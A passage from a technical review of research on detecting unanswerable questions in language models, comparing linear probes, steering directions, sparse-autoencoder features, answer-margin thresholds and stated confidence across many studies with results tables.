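Lavi and colleagues also applied the four directions to SelfAware and CREPE, where questions are unanswerable for reasons other than a missing fact in a passage. With new thresholds, F1 was 71 to 79 on SelfAware and 59 to 62 on CREPE. With the old thresholds, it was 46 to 57 on SelfAware and 36 to 46 on CREPE. If these are macro-averages, guessing would score a little under 50, so the directions barely detect CREPE's false premises.

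To find out why the detector fails, the researchers examined 100 of its errors by hand, half from SQuAD 2.0 and half from Natural Questions:

| Cause | Errors |
|---|---|
| The direction was wrong | 53 |
| The dataset's label was wrong | 26 |
| The passage contains the answer, but not clearly in the context of the question | 12 |
| Faulty grammar makes the question unclear | 6 |
| The passage makes sense only with its title | 3 |

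One question labeled unanswerable asks where in the body the ileum is, but its passage describes the ileum as the last part of the small intestine, which arguably answers the question. Another asks about an agent of "MAC" when the passage mentions only "MCA". The misspelling counts as a different name under the label, but the detector apparently did not register the difference.

Of the 26 wrong labels, 18 were in Natural Questions. The directions misclassify about 20% of that dataset's test questions, so if this sample is typical, wrong labels account for about 7 of those 20 percentage points. The researchers didn't check the questions that the detector seemed to get right, so those may include more wrong labels.

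### What steering shows

Lavi and colleagues then steered the models with the chosen direction at different strengths. When they added the direction at the highest strength, the models abstained on 96.8% of unanswerable questions and 95.2% of answerable ones. When they subtracted it at the same strength, the models abstained on 19.4% of unanswerable questions and 2.0% of answerable ones.

The direction therefore strongly affects whether the model abstains. The intervention is also more informative than Slobodkin and colleagues' erasure at the last layer, because it takes place near the middle of the model.

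The steering effect doesn't show that the model uses this direction to judge whether a passage contains the answer. The direction might instead represent a readiness to abstain for any reason. Lavi and colleagues chose it because it raised the probability of "un" on both answerable and unanswerable validation questions, then measured its steering effect on validation questions, so a large effect was to be expected, including on questions that have an answer.

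The detection results don't settle this either. Since the direction has higher recall than the hint prompt, it must flag some unanswerable questions that the model would answer. But a direction that measured readiness to abstain would also flag such questions if its threshold were low.

*Abstention Direction in Large Language Models* (2026) provides evidence that a vector can control abstention without representing answerability. Itai, Hirako and Yamagiwa computed three difference-of-means vectors for Qwen3-4B, one each for ambiguous questions, questions about invented people or works, and harmful requests. Adding the vector for ambiguous questions or for invented subjects made the model abstain more, even on answerable questions. Random vectors had no effect.

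Each vector also affected at least one of the other kinds of question. In one example, the model at first didn't recognize Susie Trenton, an invented film character. When the researchers subtracted the vector for harmful requests, the model named an invented actress as the one who played her. That vector came from harmful and harmless instructions, so it had no obvious connection to whether a film character exists.

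The three vectors overlap only slightly, with cosine similarities between 0.09 and 0.19 at the layers where each worked best. Itai and colleagues say it is still unclear what the directions represent.

Their experiment also shows how much the training questions matter. Any average difference between the two sets of questions ends up in the vector, even if it has nothing to do with abstaining. The researchers therefore built matched pairs that share a template, such as "Who wrote the novel ...?" with a real title in one version and an invented title in the other. Vectors from 64 such pairs steered the model more strongly than vectors from unrelated datasets, although the test questions came from the same templates, which gave the matched vectors an advantage. The concern about unrelated differences still applies to Lavi and colleagues' data. In Natural Questions, for example, the answerable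 and unanswerable classes contain different paragraphs, so the vector may partly reflect how those paragraphs differ.

A more direct test would ask the model to write a specific word if the passage lacks the answer, "yes" in some runs and "no" in others. A vector that represents answerability should push the model toward "yes" in the first case and "no" in the second. A vector that only makes the model abstain might do neither.

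### The best direction for detecting and the best for steering

Lavi and colleagues choose a vector for its steering effect, then use it for detection. Earlier research on true and false statements had shown that the best vector for one of these purposes is not necessarily the best for the other. In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) compared vectors found by logistic regression and by difference of means in Llama 2 models. Both kinds of vector classified statements about equally well. Marks and Tegmark then added each vector to the hidden states of false statements and measured the effect on a scale where 1 means that the model treats false statements as true with the same confidence as it does true ones. In one test on the 13-billion-parameter model, the difference of means scored 0.85 and logistic regression 0.33. *MURANO* (2026), which presents a software library for such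 experiments, repeated the difference-of-means test and got 0.88.

In *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, Sadeghi and Becker (November 2026) tested directions between these two extremes by varying $\lambda$ in the formula for $w_\lambda$ on Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-3-12B. A strong push changes everything a model writes, so they compared directions at strengths that changed the model's predictions on unrelated Wikipedia sentences by the same amount.

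For truthfulness and sentiment, detection worked best when $\lambda$ was about equal to the average variance of the numbers in the hidden state, with an AUROC of 0.96 to 0.98, compared with 0.60 to 0.89 for the plain difference of means. Steering worked best when $\lambda$ was about 10 to 300 times as large, which gives a direction much closer to the difference of means. For truthfulness, a direction close to the best one for detection had only 21% to 64% of the steering effect of the difference of means.

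These results suggest that a direction chosen for steering is unlikely to be the best detector on familiar data, which fits the classifier's small lead within each dataset. They don't explain why the direction did better on new datasets.

The separation is less clear for "unknown", the concept in Sadeghi and Becker's work that is closest to answerability. They sampled six answers to each of 4,000 factual questions and labeled a question "unknown" if none was correct. On wrong answers that varied from sample to sample, steering the model with the best detector for this label was 73% to 100% as strong as steering it with the difference of means.

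Steering toward "unknown" raised abstention on these uncertain errors by 44, 30 and 18 percentage points in the three models, compared with 7, 9 and 1 points for a random direction. On wrong answers that stayed nearly the same across samples, steering toward "unknown" raised abstention by only 5, 4 and 2 points. It also turned 7%, 3% and 1% of previously correct answers into abstentions. At this moderate strength, the wrong answers that steering stops are mostly uncertain errors.

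This experiment is hard to interpret for the same reason as Lavi and colleagues'. The models had already abstained on 68% to 92% of the questions labeled "unknown". Sadeghi and Becker acknowledge that their direction mainly separates questions a model will decline from questions it will answer correctly.

### Detectors from sparse autoencoders

A *sparse autoencoder* supplies many ready-made directions. It is a small network that learns, without labels, to rebuild a model's hidden states from a large dictionary of vectors, using only a few of them at a time. Its first half, the encoder, turns a hidden state into a long list of numbers called *features*, and its second half, the decoder, uses them to rebuild the hidden state:

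$$a = \text{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}h + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{h} = \sum_j a_j d_j + b_{\text{dec}}$$

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Each $d_j$ is a vector in the dictionary, and $a_j$ is the amount of it in this hidden state. Training brings $\hat{h}$ close to $h$ while keeping most features at zero. Researchers hope each feature will then correspond to one recognizable concept, and that one of those concepts is answerability. A detector based on a single feature needs only a scale and a threshold.

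*Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?* (Heindrich, Torr and colleagues, 2025) searched for such features in public autoencoders for Gemma 2, each with 131,000 features. The search used 2,000 SQuAD questions, and linear probes were trained on the same questions. On other SQuAD questions, the best features were about 80% accurate and the probes about 90%. The probes' higher accuracy isn't surprising, because training a probe sets a weight for every number in the hidden state.

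They then tested both on four other datasets:

- IDK contains short passages with questions in the style of SQuAD. A few of the top features matched the probe here.
- BoolQ contains yes/no questions about passages, and the features did badly on it.
- Equations asks for the result of a calculation, and in the unanswerable cases one variable has no value. Several features and the probe did well at layer 31, but much worse at layer 20.
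- Celebrity asks for the age of either a famous actor or someone with a made-up name. The probe did badly, while a few features did fairly well.

When the researchers searched each dataset directly, they found a feature that was more than 80% accurate on it. Luck can't explain this, because even on IDK, the smallest dataset, with 484 examples, the best of 131,000 random guessers would get only about 60% right. But these were often not the features found by searching on SQuAD, so labeled questions from one dataset weren't enough to find the good features for another. Combining up to five features improved accuracy on SQuAD, but on new data the combinations were no better than the best single feature.

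A feature that separates answerable from unanswerable questions on one dataset may not represent answerability. On Celebrity, a feature that responds to famous names would be enough. The passage never gives the person's age, so the labels depend on what the model knows.

Heindrich and colleagues also trained ten probes on different random samples of SQuAD questions. The probes had similar weights, but their accuracy on new datasets varied widely. This agrees with the classifier's poor transfer in Lavi and colleagues' experiment, but Heindrich and colleagues didn't test a difference-of-means direction.

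*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared all three methods on 500 concepts at each of four layers in Gemma 2 models, though answerability wasn't its focus. It found that the difference of means was among the best methods for detecting a concept in text and that sparse autoencoders weren't competitive. For steering, ordinary prompts beat every other method. *Steering LLMs?* (2026) disputes the conclusion about steering and argues that sparse autoencoders can outperform simple baselines.

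More recent work uses autoencoder features to control abstention. In *Dr. No*, Hasanov, Renzulli and colleagues (2026) used SUM's mathematics problems to find features of Qwen3.5-2B that differed between correct abstentions and correct answers. They then steered the model with three abstention features and three answer features, steering more strongly when the abstention features were already active. This worked best on other mathematics problems and less well on MuSiQue.

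## Where the signal is lost between hidden state and answer

A probe and a yes/no prompt can start from the same hidden states and still disagree, so some information must get lost before the model writes its answer. The model first computes the answer margin, its score for YES minus its score for NO, as a weighted sum of the numbers in its last hidden state. If it has to choose one of the two words, it then writes YES when the margin is above zero and NO when it is below. The first step reduces thousands of numbers to one, and the second keeps only that number's sign. Both steps can lose information about the correct answer but cannot add any.

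Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, measured how much information survives each step.

### A model that answers YES every time

The models had to judge whether a conclusion followed from a list of premises by logical deduction. The test set had 600 valid conclusions and 600 invalid ones. Each invalid conclusion differed from a valid one by a single change, usually one that turned a statement into its opposite.

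Qwen3-0.6B answered YES to all 1,200 items, so its accuracy was exactly 50%. It also answered YES to another 503 invalid conclusions, and reversing the order of the two options in the prompt made no difference.

A logistic-regression probe on the same model's hidden states separated valid from invalid conclusions with an AUROC of 0.964 and classified 89.8% of them correctly. The arguments come from 30 logical structures, each written in 20 subject areas, and the researchers always tested the probe on a structure absent from its training data.

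Part of the probe's signal comes from some invalid conclusions sounding implausible by themselves. Even without the premises, a probe had an AUROC of 0.817. But for invalid conclusions that keep the same words and swap who does what, removing the premises cut the AUROC from 0.915 to 0.592. The hidden states therefore do reflect whether those conclusions follow from the premises.

The answer margin, which needs no training, had an AUROC of 0.887. Most of the information therefore remains after the first step, and the model loses all of it at the second.

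### How good ranking can give chance accuracy

Five invented margins show how this can happen:

| Conclusion | Margin | Model's answer | Margin minus 3.2 | Corrected answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Valid | 4.1 | YES | 0.9 | YES |
| Valid | 3.6 | YES | 0.4 | YES |
| Valid | 2.7 | YES | −0.5 | NO |
| Invalid | 2.9 | YES | −0.3 | NO |
| Invalid | 1.8 | YES | −1.4 | NO |

The valid conclusion has the higher margin in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUROC is 0.83. But every margin is above zero, so the model answers YES each time. It gets every valid conclusion right and every invalid one wrong, for an average accuracy of 50% over the two classes. Subtracting 3.2 from every margin leaves the ranking unchanged but raises the average accuracy to 83%, because the answers are then right for two of the three valid conclusions and both invalid ones.

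In Qwen3-0.6B, the average margin was 4.6 standard deviations above zero. If the margins were normally distributed, only about two in a million would be negative. Villuri and colleagues fitted a single threshold on 29 of the structures, tested it on the remaining one, and repeated this for every structure. Accuracy rose from 50.0% to 81.0%. The threshold was about 2.93, so the corrected rule accepts a YES only when P(YES) is above about 95%.

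The correction doesn't need labels if the share of valid conclusions is known. Half the conclusions here were valid, so placing the threshold at the median margin also gave 81.0%. If only 5% of the questions an assistant receives were unanswerable, a median threshold would still flag half of all questions, so the threshold would have to be set at a different percentile. Another method without labels estimates the offset from a prompt that contains a placeholder such as "N/A" instead of real content, but it reached only 55.9%.

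A similar correction works on other yes/no questions. *RBCorr* (Bhatt and Ivanova, 2026) averages the log-probabilities of each possible answer over 100 questions with equal numbers of each correct answer, then subtracts those averages from the model's scores on new questions. For a yes/no question, this means subtracting the average margin. Bhatt and Ivanova tested 12 models on several datasets. One dataset asks simple questions about short texts, such as whether Julie is in the bedroom after a text says she went to the park. On that dataset, the correction raised the accuracy of Llama-3.1-8B from 59.0% to 87.9%. The version trained to follow instructions started at 86.6% and gained only 2.1 points. Across the yes/no datasets, these models leaned moderately toward NO, so the offset doesn't always favor YES.

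### Telling a wrong threshold from missing information

When a model's printed answers are no better than chance, Villuri and colleagues distinguish three possible causes by comparing the AUROC of the margin with that of a probe:

| Cause | Margin | Probe | What would help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong threshold | High | High | A new threshold |
| Information present but not read out | Near 0.5 | High | Access to the hidden states |
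| Information absent | Near 0.5 | Near 0.5 | Neither |

Qwen3-0.6B mainly has the wrong threshold, but the probe's lead of 0.08 over the margin means that the model also fails to read out some of the information. "Absent" in the last row is too strong if taken literally, because the test shows only that a linear probe can't find the information, and a more complex classifier might find it.

To check that a probe doesn't find a signal everywhere, the researchers built a task about an ant that moves on a grid. The prompt lists the moves and proposes a final position. Every false position is the true end of some other path, so a classifier that sees only the position does no better than chance (AUROC 0.500). Qwen3-0.6B again answered YES every time. On paths of four to six moves, the margin had an AUROC of 0.538 and the probe 0.581, so there was almost no signal to recover. On paths of two or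 three moves, the margin had an AUROC of 0.587 and the probe 0.704. The model had computed part of the answer on these shorter paths, but its margin reflected little of it.

### Wording, worked examples and model size

If the threshold is the main problem, changing the prompt should change accuracy by shifting the margins rather than by reordering them. Villuri and colleagues tested this on five models from three families by varying the prompt's phrasing, answer words and option order. Across 90 combinations with meaningful answer words, accuracy was lower when the average margin was further from zero, with a rank correlation of −0.93. The margin's AUROC varied much less than accuracy.

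Each wording therefore needs its own threshold. A threshold fitted to a different wording gave accuracies of only 63% to 83%. Similarly, when Bhatt and Ivanova applied a correction from one prompt format to another, it kept at least 80% of its benefit in only about one case in ten.

Arbitrary answer symbols can cause an error that moving the threshold can't fix. When a 4-billion-parameter model had to write "B" for a valid conclusion and "A" for an invalid one, its margin had an AUROC of 0.03 with one order of the options, which means the ranking was almost perfectly backwards. Reversing the answers would fix this, and a logistic regression on the margin could learn to do so from labelled examples.

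Worked examples help mostly by shifting the margins. With four examples in the prompt, the average margin of Qwen3-0.6B moved from 4.64 standard deviations above zero to 0.01, and accuracy rose from 50.0% to 81.9%. The AUROC barely changed, from 0.880 to 0.893. A shift in the margins may also explain why adding two examples helped so much in Peng and colleagues' experiment and hurt one of the models that Slobodkin and colleagues tested, but neither team measured the margins. Letting the model reason at length raised accuracy further, to 90.2%. The best threshold on the original margins achieves much less, so the reasoning must have produced new information.

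In larger models, the probe's advantage over the margin nearly disappears:

| | 0.6B | 4B | 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of the written reply | 50.0% | 93.2% | 84.8% |
| Accuracy when restricted to YES or NO | 50.0% | 92.3% | 94.3% |
| Accuracy with a corrected threshold | 81.0% | 92.7% | 94.2% |
| Margin AUROC | 0.887 | 0.979 | 0.980 |
| Probe AUROC | 0.964 | 0.989 | 0.989 |

The 8B model's written replies did worse than the 4B model's because 113 of its 1,200 replies contained neither YES nor NO, and the researchers counted those as errors. Anyone who compared only the written replies with the probe would have wrongly concluded that the larger model conceals more.

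The probe can still correct some of a larger model's mistakes. It correctly classified 63.4% of the 82 conclusions that the 4B model misjudged, or about 52. Its overall accuracy was 95.0%, compared with 93.2% for the model, which implies that it misjudged about 30 conclusions that the model got right.

### Free answers are harder to study

Much research on hidden knowledge has models write answers freely and tests whether a probe can predict if they are correct. Villuri and colleagues first tried this design, having models write their own conclusions from the premises. They compared the probe with a classifier that saw only ten visible features of the answer, such as its length and whether it was complete. When they judged correctness by matching keywords, the visible-feature classifier had an AUROC of 0.870 on new structures, and the probe had 0.856. When they used more careful labels from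 two leading language models, the visible-feature classifier beat the probe by 12 to 13 points on a 4B model.

These models often failed by writing fragments, which can be recognized from the text without hidden states. The keyword labels also made the probe look better than it was, since they depended partly on the same visible features. Hidden states may still contain more information than the text, but this design can't test that. The researchers therefore switched to yes/no questions, where the reply is a single word.

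### What a fair comparison needs

These results all concern logical validity or positions on a grid, and they come from synthetic English text and models of at most 8 billion parameters. Applying them to unanswerable questions is an inference. It is plausible for questions about a passage, because there too the model has to check a claim against supplied text. It also fits Slobodkin and colleagues' finding that abstentions often ranked just below the top reply.

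A badly placed threshold is a less plausible explanation for other kinds of question, because changing the threshold cannot improve a poor ranking. In Chen and colleagues' tests, P(YES) ranked questions only a little better than chance. *Two Axes of LLM Abstention* (Wagner, 2026) tested elicited scores on CREPE's false premises, and these also ranked questions weakly.

A fair comparison should therefore use the answer margin rather than the word the model prints, and fit the margin's threshold on the same labelled questions used to train the probe. It should also report AUROC for both methods, use ordinary answer words, and include a classifier given only the text. Earlier comparisons, such as the one by Peng and colleagues, do not meet all these conditions. Qwen3-0.6B always answered YES, yet its margins ranked the conclusions well, so Llama 2's near-constant "yes" in Ji and colleagues'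 test does not show that the prompt was useless.

Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Training Negatives Still Matter After Calibrating Answerability Readouts*, come closest to a fair comparison on unanswerable questions. They gave Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B a hint prompt and computed the probability of the complete reply "UNANSWERABLE", without making the models write it. Labelled questions then served to convert both this output score and a mid-network probe's score into probabilities. On 1,312 new questions from SQuAD 2.0, the Brier scores (lower is better) were as follows:

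| Detector | Qwen2.5-7B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|
| Output score | 0.097 | 0.119 |
| Probe | 0.088 | 0.099 |
| Both combined | 0.085 | 0.095 |

Zhang and colleagues also trained the output score on the same labelled questions as the probe, with each token's probability as a separate input. The combined detector still did better, so the hidden states contain a little information that this output score misses.

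The difference shrank further when the detectors were used to decide which of the models' answers to keep. The two models answered all 11,873 questions in SQuAD 2.0's development set, and each detector replaced the answers it flagged with an abstention. The score, from 0 to 100, gives full credit for abstaining on an unanswerable question and partial credit for an answer that shares some words with the reference answer.

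| Rule | Qwen2.5-7B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|
| Keep every reply | 81.5 | 70.7 |
| Withhold by output score | 81.7 | 78.1 |
| Withhold by probe | 82.7 | 78.9 |
| Withhold by both combined | 83.8 | 79.7 |

The probe beats the output score by about one point for Qwen and 0.7 for Gemma, though the Gemma lead is within the margin of error. Converting Qwen's output score into a probability differently would have reduced the Qwen lead to 0.3.

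The choice of training questions mattered more than the choice between probe and output score. Removing the passages from the unanswerable training questions lowered the probe's result for Qwen from 82.7 to 78.7, below the result for keeping every reply. A probe trained this way can learn to detect missing passages, which doesn't help when every test question has a passage.

### Probes compared with stated confidence

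Several 2026 studies compare probes with the confidence a model states in words or numbers. They test how well each predicts whether an answer is correct, rather than whether the question is answerable. They usually report the *expected calibration error* (ECE), which groups answers by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy, weighted by group size. If a model gives 60 answers with a stated confidence of 90% and 50% are correct, and 40 answers with a stated confidence of 60% and 55% are correct, its ECE is 0.6 × 0.40 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.26.

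Kale (2026), in *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models*, asked five open models of 8 to 32 billion parameters how likely they were to answer correctly, once before answering and once afterwards. Before the answer, probes had a lower ECE than stated confidence by 0.18 and a higher AUROC by 0.11 on factual questions. On logic questions, the differences were 0.20 and 0.09, and on mathematics only 0.01 and 0.05. Probes also did better after the answer. But the probes were trained on labelled examples, while the models' stated confidence was used without adjustment, so some of the gain in ECE may come only from rescaling. Rescaling can't explain the gain in AUROC, because it doesn't change the ranking.

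ECE can also be lower for the less useful signal. Ghosh and colleagues rescaled stated confidence, then compared it with a probe on 842 questions. Stated confidence had the lower ECE (0.037 compared with 0.050) because the rescaled values stayed close to the models' average accuracy. But the probe separated right from wrong answers better and had the lower Brier score (0.152 compared with 0.171).

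Stated confidence may rank answers poorly because it reflects a model's willingness to give an answer more than whether the answer is correct. Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, had four models answer multiple-choice questions and state their confidence. The models later saw their answers again and decided whether to give each one to a user or reply "I don't know". When models stated confidence as a number, its AUROC for predicting this decision was typically 0.20 higher than its AUROC for predicting correctness. The typical difference was only 0.02 for the probability that the model assigned to its chosen option, which also predicted correctness better than stated confidence did.

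One possible explanation is that models abstain whenever their stated confidence is low. Stated confidence would then predict abstention well even if it were only a noisy estimate of correctness. To test this, Kumaran removed the part of stated confidence that the option probabilities could predict. The remainder still predicted abstention but was almost useless for predicting correctness.

Miao and Ungar (2026), in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, looked for the same separation inside three open models. They trained one linear probe to predict accuracy and another to predict stated confidence. The two probes' weights were nearly at right angles, with a cosine similarity below 0.04. They conclude that the models contain good information about their own accuracy but don't use it when they state a confidence. If they are right, this failure differs from the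 one in the logic task, where the threshold was wrong.

The angle by itself is weak evidence for this. In Villuri and colleagues' models, the direction behind the YES/NO margin had a cosine similarity of only 0.19 to 0.26 with the difference between the average hidden states of valid and invalid conclusions. But in the 4B model, the margin direction still separated the two classes as well as the probe did. Miao and Ungar's intervention is stronger evidence. They read the probe's accuracy estimate, then steered the model until its stated confidence matched, which reduced calibration error by a factor of four to seven.

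### Teaching a model to state its probe's score

Steering and probes both need access to hidden states, which users of a commercial model don't have. *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (Xi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes Probe-SD (probe-guided self-distillation), a method that uses a probe only during training so that the finished model can give a better estimate of its confidence in ordinary text.

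Their probe uses the hidden state between the end of a model's reasoning and the start of its answer. They trained it on 10,000 trivia questions to predict whether the answer would be correct. On new trivia questions, it had an ECE of 0.015, compared with 0.178 for the confidence that Qwen3-14B stated. On EntityQuestions, a factual dataset it had not seen in training, it had 0.014 compared with 0.529. Probe-SD then has five steps:

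1. The model answers each training question 20 times, with its reasoning and a confidence from 1 to 100.
2. The probe gives each answer a probability $p$ of being correct.
3. A program replaces every confidence number in the text with $100p$, rounded.
4. Another language model discards texts whose tone doesn't fit the new number, such as "definitely true" beside a confidence of 35.
5. The researchers train the base version of the same model, from before its training as an assistant, on 10,000 of the remaining texts.

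In one of these texts, the model had named York as the first British city to be a European City of Culture, with a confidence of 85. The correct answer is Glasgow. The probe gave York a probability of 0.665, so the program changed 85 to 66 but kept the wrong answer. The training therefore teaches the model how confident to be without teaching it the right answer.

Xi and colleagues tested the result on trivia and on three other sets of factual questions:

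| Source of Qwen3-14B's confidence | ECE, trivia | ECE, other datasets | AUROC, other datasets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original stated confidence | 0.178 | 0.542 | 0.715 |
| The same, rescaled on trivia | 0.013 | 0.274 | 0.714 |
| Training on the share of correct answers | 0.093 | 0.227 | 0.747 |
| Probe-SD | 0.024 | 0.113 | 0.783 |
| Probe-SD, averaged over each question | 0.012 | 0.099 | 0.785 |
| ConfTuner | 0.048 | 0.125 | 0.815 |

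Rescaling the original numbers worked very well on trivia but much less well on other datasets. Training on the same texts without replacing the numbers left the ECE on other datasets at 0.522, so the probe's scores account for nearly all of the improvement. Accuracy on trivia rose from 72.9% to 74.9%, mainly because training started from the base model. Accuracy fell in Cacioli's similar experiment.

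The probe's scores make better training labels than the measured share of correct answers, even though the measured share is the more accurate estimate for the training questions. To find out why, Xi and colleagues trained models on two hybrid sets of labels. Labels that ranked the texts like the probe but took their values from the measured shares gave an ECE of 0.145 on the other datasets. Labels with the opposite combination gave 0.233. The benefit therefore came from the probe's ranking. They suggest that a model can learn this ranking because it comes from the model's own hidden states, while the measured shares also contain variation that the model can only memorize.

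This kind of training can also work without a probe. ConfTuner, an earlier method, trains the final confidence directly on whether answers are correct, and it ranked answers on the other datasets better than Probe-SD did. But its confidence was less consistent. When its replies also gave a confidence during the reasoning, the final number differed from it by more than 20 points in 28% of cases, compared with 0.1% for Probe-SD.

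The probe's scores mostly show which questions the model can answer, not which of its answers to a question is right. Among different answers to the same question, its AUROC was only 0.650, and choosing the highest-scoring answer worked about as well as a majority vote. The probe also missed confident mistakes. When Qwen3-14B chose the same wrong option regardless of the order of the options, the probe still gave that option an average probability of 0.67. All the questions in these tests have answers, so it remains unknown whether a model trained this way would state low confidence when a passage doesn't contain the answer.

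## Why models answer questions they internally mark as unanswerable

Users usually ask a model a question without also asking whether it has an answer, and the model either answers or objects. When a model answers an unanswerable question, it may have failed to detect the problem, or it may have detected the problem and answered anyway. A probe is much more useful in the second case, because in the first the hidden states may contain no sign of the problem.

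### Reasoning models that find the flaw and carry on

Reasoning models write out their working, which can show whether they noticed a flaw in a problem. In *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) gave five of these models the altered mathematics problems in SUM and UMWP. They prompted the models to add no assumptions and to reply "I don't know", with a reason, if a problem lacked information. The models abstained on 16.9% to 54.2% of the unanswerable problems in SUM and on 30.7% to 82.3% of those in UMWP, which has simpler word problems.

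The failures took two forms. In some, the model supplied the missing information itself. One model calculated the savings on an appliance using a $9.99 handling charge that the problem never mentioned. (Many SUM problems come from published competitions, so a model might also remember a number from the original version.) In others, the model reasoned in circles until it reached the limit of 10,000 tokens. One problem used an undefined operation, ⊗. The model wrote that the problem might lack sufficient information, then considered whether the operation was associative. These loops were more common on SUM, and made-up answers on UMWP.

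Liu and colleagues interrupted the failed attempts at several points and asked the models for a final answer. In more than half of the loops, the model replied "I don't know" at least once. When the researchers asked why the problem was unanswerable, it often gave the right reason. They conclude that the models recognize the flaw but lack the confidence to act on it.

This evidence is weaker than it looks. Asking the model why a problem is unanswerable tells it that the problem has a flaw, and interrupting it several times gives it several chances to respond correctly. A model halfway through a difficult but answerable problem might also say "I don't know", so the test needs to be run on answerable problems too.

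The researchers also trained linear probes on 2,000 pairs of answerable and unanswerable SUM problems, using the output of each layer's attention step. For a new problem, they averaged the probe's probabilities over all the tokens written so far. Accuracy rose steadily as the reasoning went on and ended above 80% for most models. But by then the model may already have written that information is missing, and its hidden states reflect that text, so the high accuracy doesn't show that the model has detected anything beyond what it has written.

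### Interrupting the reasoning

Liu and colleagues used the probe to decide when to intervene. At the end of each stretch of reasoning, marked by a word such as "wait", the probe estimates the probability that the problem is unanswerable. If the estimate exceeds a threshold, a program inserts a warning that the problem may lack information, with instructions to make no assumptions and to stop and write "I don't know" if the reasoning depends on something missing. The program also makes the model end its reasoning early.

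The table shows the results on SUM. The last two columns give accuracy on answerable problems, and all figures except AUROC are percentages.

| Model | Probe AUROC | Abstention before | Abstention after | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 0.879 | 16.9 | 60.9 | 62.0 | 60.9 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 0.912 | 21.1 | 73.9 | 69.7 | 67.3 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 0.908 | 37.0 | 74.3 | 70.4 | 68.0 |
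| Qwen3-8B | 0.925 | 47.2 | 75.3 | 60.9 | 61.6 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.936 | 54.2 | 78.2 | 66.6 | 65.0 |

Abstention rose by 24 to 53 points, while accuracy fell by at most 2.5 points. The models also wrote 31% to 54% fewer tokens on the unanswerable problems. Most of the new abstentions came with a correct explanation. For the Llama model, the share of unanswerable problems with a correct explanation rose from 14.4% to 53.2%. The inserted instruction doesn't identify the missing information, so the model must have found it.

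The instruction matters more than early stopping. With the instruction alone, the Llama model abstained on 43.3% of the unanswerable problems. With early stopping alone, it abstained on 26.1%, and made-up answers rose from 27.8% to 33.4%.

The researchers also tried a trigger that needs no probe, which asks the model for an interim answer at each pause and intervenes if the reply is "I don't know". Using the probe produced more abstention than using interim answers for all five models on SUM, by 4 to 32 points. On UMWP, which wasn't used to train the probe, the probe produced more abstention for four models, but interim answers produced 4 points more for Qwen3-8B. Accuracy on answerable problems usually fell less with the probe. However, the probe was trained on thousands of labeled examples, while the interim answers used none. The researchers didn't test inserting the instruction for every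 problem, so it is unclear how much of the gain depends on detecting which problems are unanswerable.

### A direction for impossible problems

Some questions in mathematics and code are also unanswerable because they break a formal rule. The cotangent of −540° is undefined, and the Python expression `(1).startswith("1")` raises an error because numbers have no `startswith` method. Models sometimes answer "0" to the first and "True" to the second. Du and Hu (2026), in *Recognition–Refusal Misalignment in LLMs*, call such questions structurally impossible. They built 1,600 mathematics prompts and 1,600 code prompts, in matched pairs of one possible and one impossible question, and tested 11 models with 1.7 to 70 billion parameters.

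A difference-of-means direction in the hidden states before the first word of the reply separated possible from impossible prompts with a mean AUROC of 0.907. First removing the 100 directions along which the possible prompts varied most, to reduce the influence of topic and format, raised the mean to 0.939.

Du and Hu then asked why this signal doesn't stop the models from answering. Arditi and colleagues had found in 2024 that a single direction largely controls whether a chat model refuses a harmful request. Du and Hu compared this refusal direction with the direction that marks a question as unanswerable, and found an average cosine similarity of only 0.087. The two should point the same way if models also used the refusal direction to decline unanswerable questions.

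If two directions are *orthogonal* (at right angles), moving a hidden state along one leaves its projection on the other unchanged. A cosine similarity of 0.087 corresponds to an angle of about 85°, so moving 10 units along the first direction changes the projection on the second by only 0.87 units. The overlap is small, but chance doesn't explain it. Two random directions in 4,096 dimensions typically have a cosine similarity of about 0.016 in magnitude, and the values Du and Hu found were 2 to 13 times their baseline for random directions.

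The result depends on removing the 100 directions first. Without this step, Du and Hu found an average similarity of 0.240 between the directions they compared, and it reached 0.781 for one model on code. They attribute most of this overlap to topic, format and sentence structure. But the model's later layers receive the whole hidden state, including the part Du and Hu removed. The refusal direction alone also separated possible from impossible mathematics prompts with a mean AUROC of 0.834, so a nearly orthogonal direction can still carry much of the same information.

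Safety refusal may also be the wrong comparison. A model can answer the cotangent question well by saying that the value is undefined, which is quite different from refusing to help with a crime. In samples of 50 impossible prompts, the models essentially never used standard refusal language. Du and Hu therefore computed another direction, which separates the impossible prompts that the model called invalid (the positive class) from those it answered. This direction had an average cosine similarity of 0.40 with the impossibility direction and 0.08 with the safety refusal direction. So when models object to an impossible question, they seem to rely little on the refusal direction. If so, the angle to that direction can't explain why they object to some impossible questions and answer others.

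### Before instruction training

Instruction training, which teaches a model to act as an assistant and to refuse harmful requests, does not seem to create the gap between the two directions. Du and Hu compared six pairs of models on mathematics, each with a *base model* (the version before this training) and its instruction-trained version. Training changed the cosine similarity between the directions by −0.008 to +0.110, with an average of +0.037, so on average it slightly narrowed the gap. The impossibility direction already had a mean AUROC of about 0.98 in the base models.

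Models therefore represent the difference between possible and impossible problems before they are trained as assistants. The result about refusal is less informative because base models rarely refuse anything. In a base model, the "refusal" direction is only the difference between harmful and harmless prompts, so there was little reason to expect it to resemble the difference between 84 ÷ 4 and 84 ÷ 0. Also, five of the six pairs come from the Qwen family.

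### What happened when researchers pushed along the direction

Du and Hu tested the impossibility direction by steering four models with it. They added the direction on possible prompts, to see whether the model would call them invalid, and subtracted it on impossible prompts that the model had called invalid, to see whether it would answer. They corrected the measured effects by subtracting the effect of a random direction of the same size.

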